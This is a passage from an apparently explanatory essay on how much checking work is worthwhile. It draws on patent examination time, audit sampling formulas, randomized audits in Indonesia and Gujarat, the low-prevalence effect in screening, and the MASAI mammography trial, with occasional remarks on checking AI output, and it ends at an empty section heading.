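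This reply is good but not conclusive. Most of the early promotions come within a year, while new examiners are still learning the job, so the effect of having less time is hard to isolate. The clearest before-and-after comparison is for GS-14. Grant rates had been slipping in the years before that promotion and rose by 1.8 points after it, which is consistent with a small cut in hours, but that promotion also ends supervision. The step from GS-12 to GS-13 largely avoids both problems. It cuts hours by 13%, and the grant rate rises by 1.7 to 3.3 points. Lack of time is therefore the best explanation for the pattern, though lighter supervision may account for some of the 10 to 19 points.

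### Why hurried examiners approve

The extra mistakes that rushed patent examiners make seem to be mostly wrongful grants rather than wrongful rejections. A review of the two scholars' later work, published on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, reports that applicants were no more likely to appeal rejections by hurried examiners. This is weak evidence that wrongful rejections didn't increase, since an applicant can refile instead of appealing.

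Examiners near a deadline often issue hasty rejections, which add rounds of correspondence, according to Jotwell's account of earlier work by Frakes and Wasserman. But the applicant can answer a weak rejection, and the examiner then has to find a better argument or grant the patent.

A hurried checker tends to choose whichever verdict takes less work. For the content moderators in India, that was removing a post, because removal took fewer steps than down-ranking. In patent examination and code review, it is approval, because only the person who objects has to explain why. An employer can predict which way hurried checkers will err by measuring how long each verdict takes to deliver. Requiring reasons for approvals too, such as a note of what the examiner searched, would reduce the bias, but without extra hours, writing them would leave less time for the search.

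### Does more examination time pay for itself?

Lemley argued that light checking is the right policy. By his estimate, owners take at most about 2% of patents to court and license perhaps another 3% or 4% for royalties. Nearly two-thirds lapse early because their owners stop paying fees. Careful examination of every application would therefore mostly go to patents that nobody litigates or licenses. It would be cheaper to leave the hard questions to the courts, where lawyers and experts spend hundreds or thousands of hours on the few patents that matter. Nobody would want a thousand-hour examination of every application, so the dispute is about how much ignorance to accept.

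He estimated that doubling examination time from 18 to 36 hours would cost $1.52 billion a year and save $262 million in litigation and licensing. Even if the extra hours eliminated the 46% of litigated patents that courts were finding invalid, the saving would be $1.21 billion, still less than the cost. But he had to guess how far the number of patents granted would fall and how much more applicants would spend on lawyers.

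Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced those guesses with estimates from examiners' promotions and reached the opposite conclusion.

| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% | 27% |
| Fall in litigation costs | 10% | 44% |
| Applicants' costs per application | Up by half | Down, saving $301 million in total |
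| Total annual cost | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Total annual saving | $262 million | $904 million |

The $660 million pays for 7.7 million additional examiner hours. According to Jotwell, examiners would then grant roughly 80,000 fewer patents a year. If all of those patents would have been undeserved, preventing each one would cost about $8,250.

The savings come from three places. Patent owners would bring 2,436 fewer claims to court (counting each patent in each lawsuit separately), saving about $235,000 each. Because those lawsuits lie years ahead, Frakes and Wasserman discount the saving to $491 million. Fewer challenges before the Patent Office's appeal board would save $112 million. Applicants would save the remaining $301 million in legal fees, because examiners with more time settle an application in fewer rounds.

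The result depends on those legal fees. Without them the savings come to $603 million, which is less than the cost, though Frakes and Wasserman call it conservative to assume no savings on fees. The litigation figure is also uncertain, ranging from $332 million to $882 million before discounting, depending on how early cases settle. The Jotwell reviewer asks whether the Patent Office could hire enough good examiners, and whether $660 million is too low for an agency that was spending nearly $3 billion a year on patents.

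However, the calculation leaves out most of the harm that bad patents do. Invalid patents can keep prices high and block later inventions, and some owners use them to extract license fees from companies that would rather pay than go to court. Courts don't reliably fix this. IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004) quotes the economist Joseph Farrell and the law professor Robert Merges, who found "a grave imbalance of incentives" between patent owners and potential challengers. A company that pays to overturn a patent also frees its competitors from it, so each may wait for another to sue.

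On legal costs alone, then, doubling the hours roughly breaks even, and the wider harms probably justify more time. A smaller increase is easier to justify, since the first extra hours are likely to catch the most. The Patent Office could test this by giving extra hours to randomly chosen applications. The Jotwell review similarly criticizes the agency for running pilot programs without the randomization needed to learn from them.

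Hours per application also depend on how many applications arrive. With a fixed staff, doubling the time for each one halves the number that examiners can finish, and the backlog grows. AI may now be increasing the number of applications. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month doesn't establish a trend, but if filings stayed at 2.7 times their old level, an office that allowed 19 hours per application would have to cut that to about 7 to keep up with the same staff.

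Lemley's case for light checking depends on a second, more careful check before most of the harm is done. Some AI output gets one, such as a draft contract that lawyers on both sides will read, but a payment that an AI agent has already sent does not. The Patent Office also has little idea which of its patents will end up in court, whereas a company usually knows which of its AI system's tasks are dangerous and can concentrate its checking hours on them.

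## Audits: how much to sample and who pays the auditor

Patent examiners read every application, but financial auditors can't look at every sale and payment a large company makes, so they check a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. The sample size they need depends mainly on how rare a fault they want to rule out. Whether anyone should believe the result also depends on who chose the auditor and who pays them.

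### How many clean checks are enough

If a share *q* of a company's payments is faulty, a payment picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *q*. The chance that *n* random payments are all sound is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

An auditor who finds no faults in *n* checks would like to conclude that the fault rate is below *q*. The usual convention is to require 95% confidence. This means choosing *n* large enough that a fault rate of *q* or more would produce a clean sample at most 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

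*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 3/*q*

because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, when *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*.

To rule out a fault rate of 1%, an auditor has to check about 300 payments and find no faults. Ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000 such checks. The total number of payments hardly matters unless the sample includes a large share of them. In a batch of 1,000, for example, about 260 clean checks are enough to rule out 1%.

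These figures hold only if the checker catches every fault. If the checker catches only a fraction *d* of faults, a random check finds one with probability *q* · *d*, so the number of clean checks needed rises to about 3/(*q* · *d*).

| Fault rate to rule out | Checker catches every fault | Checker catches 80% | Checker catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 375 | 600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 37,500 | 60,000 |

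If each check takes five minutes and costs $2, a perfect checker needs 25 hours and $600 to rule out a 1% fault rate, but 2,500 hours and $60,000 to rule out a 0.01% rate. If the checker catches only 60% of these rarer faults, the cost rises to $100,000. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence of a low fault rate until someone has measured *d*, the share of faults the checker catches, for example by seeding faults.

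A clean sample is also hard to get, even when the fault rate is below the limit. If the true rate is 0.5%, a perfect checker has only a 22% chance of finding no faults in 300 items. The true rate has to be about 0.07% for that chance to reach 80%. An auditor can plan in advance to tolerate one fault, which raises the sample from 300 to about 475. But it is cheating to draw a fresh 300 whenever a fault turns up and report the first clean set. With a true fault rate of 1%, an auditor who did this would more likely than not get a clean set within 14 tries.

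### Estimating, finding and deterring

Auditors sample work to estimate its fault rate, find particular faults, or deter others from causing them. A sample that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

Three hundred clean checks on a million payments are good evidence that fewer than 1% are faulty, yet nearly 10,000 faulty payments could remain. An auditor who wants to find faults should look where they are likely. If one payment in 100 is faulty overall, 300 random checks at an 80% detection rate catch two or three faults. If the auditor instead uses a risk score to choose 300 payments, and a fifth of them are faulty, the same work catches 48. But those 48 provide almost no information about the fault rate in the other payments, so an auditor who also wants to estimate the overall rate should draw a random sample and analyze it separately.

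Deterrence works through the people who would otherwise cheat or cut corners. Someone who cares only about money will cheat when

gain > chance of a check × detection rate × penalty

Suppose a contractor can save $1,000 by using less cement. If auditors visit 4% of projects and catch 80% of the cheating on those they visit, the penalty has to exceed $31,250 to make cheating unprofitable. If they visit every project, the threshold falls to $1,250. If there is no penalty, no amount of checking will deter anyone.

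When auditors check only some projects, their selection has to be hard to predict. A 20% chance of a visit can influence every contractor, but if the list leaks, four-fifths of them know they won't be visited and the rest can tidy up beforehand. Pure risk-ranked review has the same weakness, because anyone who knows how to get a low risk score can cheat safely. Sampling an AI system's work can find faults and estimate how common they are in the same way, but any deterrence acts mainly on the vendor and the staff who answer for that work.

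### Raising the chance of an audit in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether audits deter corruption in more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The experiment raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% in randomly chosen villages. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken counted the difference between the official cost and their estimate as missing spending.

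Missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2% in the audited villages, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials. Every team in those villages knew an audit was coming. The teams put more materials into the roads even though the auditors came from the program's usual government monitoring agency, which many people considered corrupt.

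More than two-thirds of the missing spending remained even when an audit was certain. Some of it may have been honest waste or error in the engineers' estimates. But audits don't catch everything, and officials who are caught aren't always punished. Audits had the most effect where officials soon faced an election, as one would expect if they feared losing office.

Checks by the villagers themselves helped much less. Inviting more of them to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money had almost no effect. Comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, bypassing the local officials whose spending was in question.

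Each audit cost $500 and improved a road by an average of $1,165, according to J-PAL's *Controlling Corruption*. After all costs and transfers, villages were $245 better off per audit. Checking every project was therefore worthwhile, but it may not have been the best use of the money. Olken compared a 4% chance of an audit with a 100% chance and tested nothing in between. If a 20% chance had achieved half the improvement, each audit would have improved roads by about $2,900. To find out how much random checking to pay for, an organization would have to test several levels of coverage.

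### What US audit inspections measure

In the United States, a company listed on the stock market hires and pays its own auditor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002, then inspects parts of some finished audits. Its inspectors record a serious deficiency if the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

In 2025, PCAOB inspectors reviewed 780 audits by 143 firms and found serious deficiencies in 23% of the audits (Jha 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The rate was 38% in 2024 and, according to the PCAOB, 46% in 2023.

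| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |
| All | 38% | 23% |

Even the six large firms differ widely. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports rates of 5% for both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that in a separate program for audits of brokerage firms, inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before.

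The 23% deficiency rate describes inspected audits and can't be extended to all US audits. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, which raises the rate. They also examine only parts of each audit, which lowers it. Of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed, they chose 48 for risk and 12 at random, and a team looking into current topics chose the other four. The random choices are meant to make selection less predictable, so they are more useful for deterring deficient audits than for estimating how common they are.

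All of Deloitte's deficient audits in 2024 and 2025 came from the risk-based selections, so the 24 random selections in those years were clean. By the formula above, 24 clean checks rule out only deficiency rates above about 12%, assuming inspectors catch every deficiency. Estimating an industry-wide average would require a much larger random sample.

An audit can be deficient even if the accounts are correct. Deloitte had three deficient audits in 2025, and the inspectors classed none of them as having an incorrect opinion. In one, Deloitte had tested too small a sample of a business unit's revenue to know whether the company's figures were accurate.

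### Better audits or a softer inspector?

The size of the Big Four's fall from 20% to 8% has made some people suspicious. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall at 1 in 14,000 and calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%.

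The new reports may reflect weaker inspection rather than better audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB and had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Audit firms can also privately contest draft findings before the board. The previous year's four reports all carried the same date, but the new ones were dated over a span of nine weeks. Kramer thinks the most likely reason for the spread is that the board or the SEC stepped in, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

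The other inspection results don't settle whether the improvement came from the audits or from the inspections. The rate for smaller US firms also fell a lot, which shouldn't have happened if regulators were only protecting the biggest firms. General leniency could explain both falls, but so could better auditing or a different choice of audits to inspect. The rate for non-US firms in global networks rose slightly, which counts against leniency toward everyone. A worldwide survey of audit regulators also showed a small increase in findings in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, so the improvement may be specific to the United States.

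A second team could re-inspect a random set of files from both years without knowing what the original inspectors had found. If it found a similar fall in deficiencies, the audits had probably improved, but if it found no fall, the original inspectors had probably become more lenient. The second team would have to report to someone other than the original inspectors.

The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants to use each audit firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients, which he said could allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). The firms know their clients well, so their assessments could make risk-based selection more accurate. But a firm would then have some influence over which of its audits the PCAOB inspects, so random selection would become a more important safeguard.

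### Do auditors need more hours?

Auditors plan more work for clients they already consider risky. Comparing deficiency rates with the hours auditors worked can therefore easily give the wrong answer about whether financial audits show the same pattern as patent examination.

Longer audits can have more deficiencies even when the extra hours help, because firms spend more time on troubled clients, whose audits are more likely to be deficient. A firm might spend 1,000 hours on each simple client and 3,000 on each troubled one, and inspectors might find deficiencies in 5% of the simple audits and 15% of the troubled ones. If the firm had spent only 2,000 hours on each troubled client, the deficiency rate for those audits might have been 25%. Fees are no better as a measure of effort, since firms tend to charge risky clients more.

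The effect of busy seasons on audit quality is similarly hard to measure. Many US companies close their books at the end of December, so their auditors have a lot of work in the first months of the year and may well miss more because they are tired. But comparing these audits with those of companies that close their books in June may not isolate the effect of fatigue, because the companies can differ in size and industry, and their audits might have been easier or harder in any month.

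PCAOB inspection reports can't separate these effects. The Deloitte report groups its results by the client's industry and revenue and by how long the firm and its lead partner had served the client, but not by hours worked or time of year. A fairer test would follow the same auditors and clients through a change in workload unrelated to the clients' risk. Promotions provided such a change for patent examiners. For auditors, it might come when a large client elsewhere in the same office moves its year-end into the busy season.

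### When polluters choose their own auditors

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollution in the factory's air emissions and wastewater. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, run with the state regulator on 473 factories, most of them textile plants.

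The low price of an audit was already a warning sign. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the factories to a reformed system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
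- A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

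Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported airborne dust above the legal limit at 7% of these factories, but 59% of the rechecks found it above the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Auditors had apparently been inventing readings that were within the limit but not suspiciously low.

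The reform made the reports much more truthful. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 35 readings over the limit for every 100 that the rechecks found, compared with about 86 under the new system. Duflo and colleagues estimate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was less likely to report a reading as legal at a factory under the new system than at one under the old, so the reform can't have worked only by attracting more honest firms. The old auditors also probably had the skill and equipment to measure pollution properly.

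About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found that average pollution at the factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For organic waste, one of the water pollutants measured, 0.30 standard deviations is about 60 milligrams per liter, twice the legal limit of 30.

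The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. The fall came mostly from the dirtiest factories, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, and that rise could be due to chance.

Penalties probably explain why the dirtiest factories responded most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% when it exceeded ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. If the regulator had ignored the audit reports, better auditing might have had no effect on pollution.

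### Which parts of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package because they had too few factories to test each part separately and expected some parts not to work without the others. For example, a factory that can choose its auditor will still look for a lenient one even if the fee comes from a central fund, and an auditor with a fixed fee can still take a bribe.

Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the start, before there was a bonus, so random assignment, central payment and rechecks together had some effect without it. When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This is good evidence that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. They had also shown auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, and that feedback may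 have caused some of the rise.

Weaker evidence suggests that the rechecks had an effect of their own. At factories under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their readings had recently been rechecked, perhaps because they realized that those factories could be checked too. Rahman's restaurant owner had to hide money so that the employee couldn't guess the right answer. Duflo and colleagues think a plain recheck can be enough here because pollution already varies unpredictably.

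Higher pay would probably not have been enough without the other changes. The researchers estimate that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about $520 more per factory, while average pay rose by only $420. Even in the second year, the best-paid auditors earned $350 more per audit than the worst-paid. A typical auditor would still have made more money per audit by inventing the figures. Fear of losing future work or official certification therefore probably mattered too, although some auditors had lower costs and could profit from honest work.

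Random assignment and central payment both removed the factory's power to reward a lenient auditor. They began at the same time for the same factories, so their effects can't be separated. An organization copying the reform should keep both until someone tests them individually.

The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on pollution equipment, and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. Duflo and colleagues call these figures tentative. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might start to collude with the auditors.

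The design would need some changes for other kinds of audit. A financial auditor takes time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial audit assignments could last longer than a year. The same is probably true for outside evaluators of AI systems, who have a similar reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them. Rechecking is also harder when there is nothing simple to measure. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney or outlet within days, but a second expert may have to redo much of an auditor's work to check whether the auditor was right to accept a bank's estimate of its future losses.

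## Screening for rare faults: baggage, mammograms and inspections

An audit that finds no faults is weak evidence if the auditor often misses them, and the share missed tends to rise when faults are rare. Cancer appears in fewer than 1% of screening mammograms, and threats in fewer than 1% of airport bags, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Screeners can miss these targets because attention fades over a long watch or because the targets are so rare, and a break can help only with fading attention.

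### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search artificial baggage images for targets. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The rarity of threats affects how searchers judge doubtful objects and when they stop looking if they have found nothing. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets are less willing to answer "yes", so they miss a larger share of them but raise fewer false alarms. They also answer "no" sooner and look at fewer objects in each image.

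Some reluctance to say "yes" is sensible. Someone who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should say "yes" only when

strength of evidence > (1 − *q*)/*q* × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

Here *q* is the fault rate, and the strength of evidence is how many times more likely a bag is to look the way it does if it contains a threat than if it doesn't. The ratio (1 − *q*)/*q* is 1 when half of the bags contain a threat and 99 when one in 100 does, so a screener who thinks both mistakes are equally bad should demand evidence 99 times as strong in the second case.

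Suppose a screener misses 7% of threats and wrongly stops 7% of harmless bags. If the screener starts to demand stronger evidence before stopping a bag, and misses rise to 30%, the standard statistical model of such decisions implies that false alarms fall to about 0.8%. In 1,000 bags with 10 threats, this change means about 2.3 more missed threats and 62 fewer harmless bags stopped. If each search costs $2, the original standard costs about $124 more in needless searches, or $54 per extra threat caught. An airport would willingly pay that. But the screener hears complaints about needless searches and almost never learns of a miss, and so may drift toward stopping fewer bags anyway.

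A more lenient standard doesn't help people find an object they never looked at. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes misses in some circumstances to people getting so used to answering "no" that they press the button too fast, and a more lenient standard doesn't help with that either. Laboratory volunteers who could correct their last answer caught these mistakes, so an undo button is a cheap precaution.

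*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments showing that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and US airport screening officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity can't explain all of these misses, since some cancers are faint and some weapons are well hidden.

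The frequency of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognize, but people who check AI output could face the same problem. A 2% fault rate might consist of forty kinds of error that each appear once in 2,000 items, and checkers could do well on the familiar kinds while missing most of the others.

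### Planted threats, feedback and rewards

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies in the laboratory, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences* reports that only one of them helped people find rare targets. This remedy placed short bursts of common targets, with feedback, among longer stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also raised false alarms, as one would expect if it mainly made people more willing to say "yes".

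Seeded faults, which employers use to measure detection, also raise the fault rate that a checker experiences. If one bag in 1,000 contains a real threat, raising the apparent rate to 1% takes about 9 fake threats per 1,000 real bags. Raising it to 10% takes 110, and raising it to 50% takes nearly 1,000, which doubles the work.

The evidence that inserting fake targets improves detection is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* presents extra test items as a way to shrink the effect, but calls it stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Two-person screening is a demanding comparison because it doubles the labor, while 110 fake items per 1,000 add only 11%. Neither paper establishes that fake threats help airport screeners catch more real weapons. Airports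 would struggle to find out, since they don't know how many real weapons get through.

Motivation seems to matter too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback* reports that both reduced the effect, though employers who give staff false feedback will presumably lose their trust once staff notice. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But frequency still had a stronger influence than reward, so a bonus for finding rare faults is unlikely to solve the problem alone.

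### Food inspectors late in the day

*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analyzed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited fewer violations when they had already spent more time inspecting that day and when an inspection risked keeping them past their usual finishing time.

*Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, a 2017 working paper on the same question, found that each successive inspection in a day yielded 3.15% fewer citations, so the fifth yielded 12% fewer than the first. Further analysis indicated that inspectors weren't simply leaving the cleaner businesses until last. Inspections that might prolong the workday also yielded 5.07% fewer citations.

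The steady decline fits fatigue, but the drop near the end of the shift may reflect a wish to go home. Ignoring a violation saves an inspector the time needed to document it, much as granting a patent saves an examiner time. More rest would help with fatigue, but inspectors who want to leave on time need an earlier last appointment.

Inspectors also cited 1.51% more violations at a business for each additional violation at the previous one. This resembles the rarity effect, since in both cases people who have recently found faults are more likely to report another.

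Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the time of day had no effect and the influence of the previous inspection doubled. A scheduler could reduce the effect of the time of day, but doubling the influence of the previous inspection would be much harder. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reported that better schedules might prevent 19 million foodborne illnesses. That figure also depends on how much extra citations improve kitchen safety, so it is much less certain than the drop in citations.

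Inspectors may also pay less attention to a place they already know. After adjusting for differences in what inspectors look for, the economists Jin and Lee found that a new restaurant inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. Rotating inspectors costs little and might catch some of the missed violations, though a newcomer takes time to learn each site.

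### A million mammograms in two different orders

In England, two people read each screening mammogram, working through batches of images from the same machine and day. If attention declines during a batch and both readers follow the same order, both will be least attentive when reading the same women's images. Reversing the order for one reader should ensure that an alert reader sees every image.

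Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested this idea at 46 screening centers (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016). A computer randomly chose whether the two readers saw each batch in the same order or opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 women per batch.

Changing the order made no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial around a gain of one cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points, so the result fairly clearly rules out the benefit they had hoped for.

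The likely reason is that detection didn't decline in the first place. An individual reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first. But the share of women whom a reader wanted to recall for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. If about 8 women in 1,000 have a cancer that the reader can detect, false alarms fell by about a third, from about 56 per 1,000 women to 38, with no measurable drop in cancers detected.

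A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes to read, so the readers may have finished before their attention faded. But the detection rate was also no lower in later batches. Across both arms of the trial, readers found cancer in 0.85% of women, whether the batch was the first of the day for both readers or the second or later for both. This comparison isn't randomized, and the median reader read only two batches a day, so it can't show what would happen after eight hours of reading.

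The trial has other limits. Readers didn't follow the assigned order for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, and at 30 of the centers the second reader could look up the first reader's decision. The result was the same at the 16 centers that hid the first reader's decision. Because cancer was rare in every batch, the trial can't show whether rarity was lowering detection throughout.

### Why the food and mammogram results differ

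In the mammogram study, women whom readers recalled had further tests, including biopsies where needed, so researchers could tell missed cancers from avoided false alarms. But nobody re-inspected the restaurants to see which violations the inspectors had missed.

If Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had counted only recalls, they would have seen a 28% drop over 40 cases and might have concluded that readers were getting careless. Ibanez and Toffel had only citations, the equivalent of recalls, so some of the missing citations may be ones that an inspector would have been wrong to make. But most probably correspond to real violations that went unrecorded, since a typical kitchen has small faults to find and writing them up takes effort.

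The jobs also differ in ways that could make food inspectors tire more than mammogram readers. Inspectors travel between sites, question staff and take measurements, and they can finish the day sooner by citing fewer violations. Mammogram readers work in short batches, read at least 5,000 cases a year and take an annual test, and their centers review cancers that appear after a clear result. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest another possibility, that readers who start out recalling women on very slight evidence can become considerably stricter before they begin to miss cancers.

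So whether long hours reduce detection depends on the job. The steady accuracy of crowd workers who could stop when they liked also suggests this. An employer can find out by spreading seeded faults evenly through the day and comparing misses and false alarms by hour. A drop in the number of items marked isn't enough to show that detection has worsened.

### The Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography

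The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every woman's images. In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each set of images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after reading the images without them. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

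*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects on workload and detection. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

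| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers are the best check on whether fewer readings led to more missed cancers. Their rate was 12% lower in the AI group (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial therefore rules out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, though it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. This is strong evidence that AI can cut checking labor without reducing detection.

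The detection rate, counting interval cancers as misses, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. But the denominators differ: doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. The additional 65 may be cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round, in which case the two rates understate the advantage of AI. Or some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. If all 65 were harmless, excluding them would lower the AI group's rate to 77%. Most of the additional cancers found at screening were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. This favors the first explanation, but the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

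### What the saving is worth

The trial counted readings rather than hours, but an earlier analysis of it, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At $120 an hour, each reading costs $2.40, so the 48,444 readings saved in the full trial are worth about $116,000, or $2.20 per woman in the AI group. If the software costs more than $2.20 per woman, the case for buying it depends on the extra cancers found or on a shortage of radiologists, which many countries have.

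Lång and colleagues also reported results by risk score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The costs below use the same $2.40 and leave out the meetings where radiologists discussed difficult cases.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Readings per cancer found | Reading cost per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 | $12,200 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | $510 |
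| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | 28 | $66 |

Risk-ranked review worked very well here. If nobody had read the images scoring 1 to 7, radiologists would have done about two-thirds fewer readings and missed six of the 244 cancers. MASAI didn't test leaving those images unread, and whether doing so would be worthwhile depends on whether finding a cancer is worth $12,200 to a health service.

Sorting by risk may also have reduced the rarity effect. Radiologists found cancer in about 7% of women with a score of 10, compared with 0.5% of women under standard screening. The researchers showed radiologists the scores, hoping this would make them more likely to recall high-risk women and less likely to recall low-risk ones. The trial can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks on suspicious areas.

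The ranking is much better at finding cancers that radiologists also find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, compared a newer version of the software with the one used in MASAI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. Many of those interval cancers may have been invisible or absent at the time of screening. Still, a company that upgrades its checking software should test it on faults that its checkers missed, because the software can improve on the faults they caught without improving on the ones they missed.

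### Conditions that made it possible

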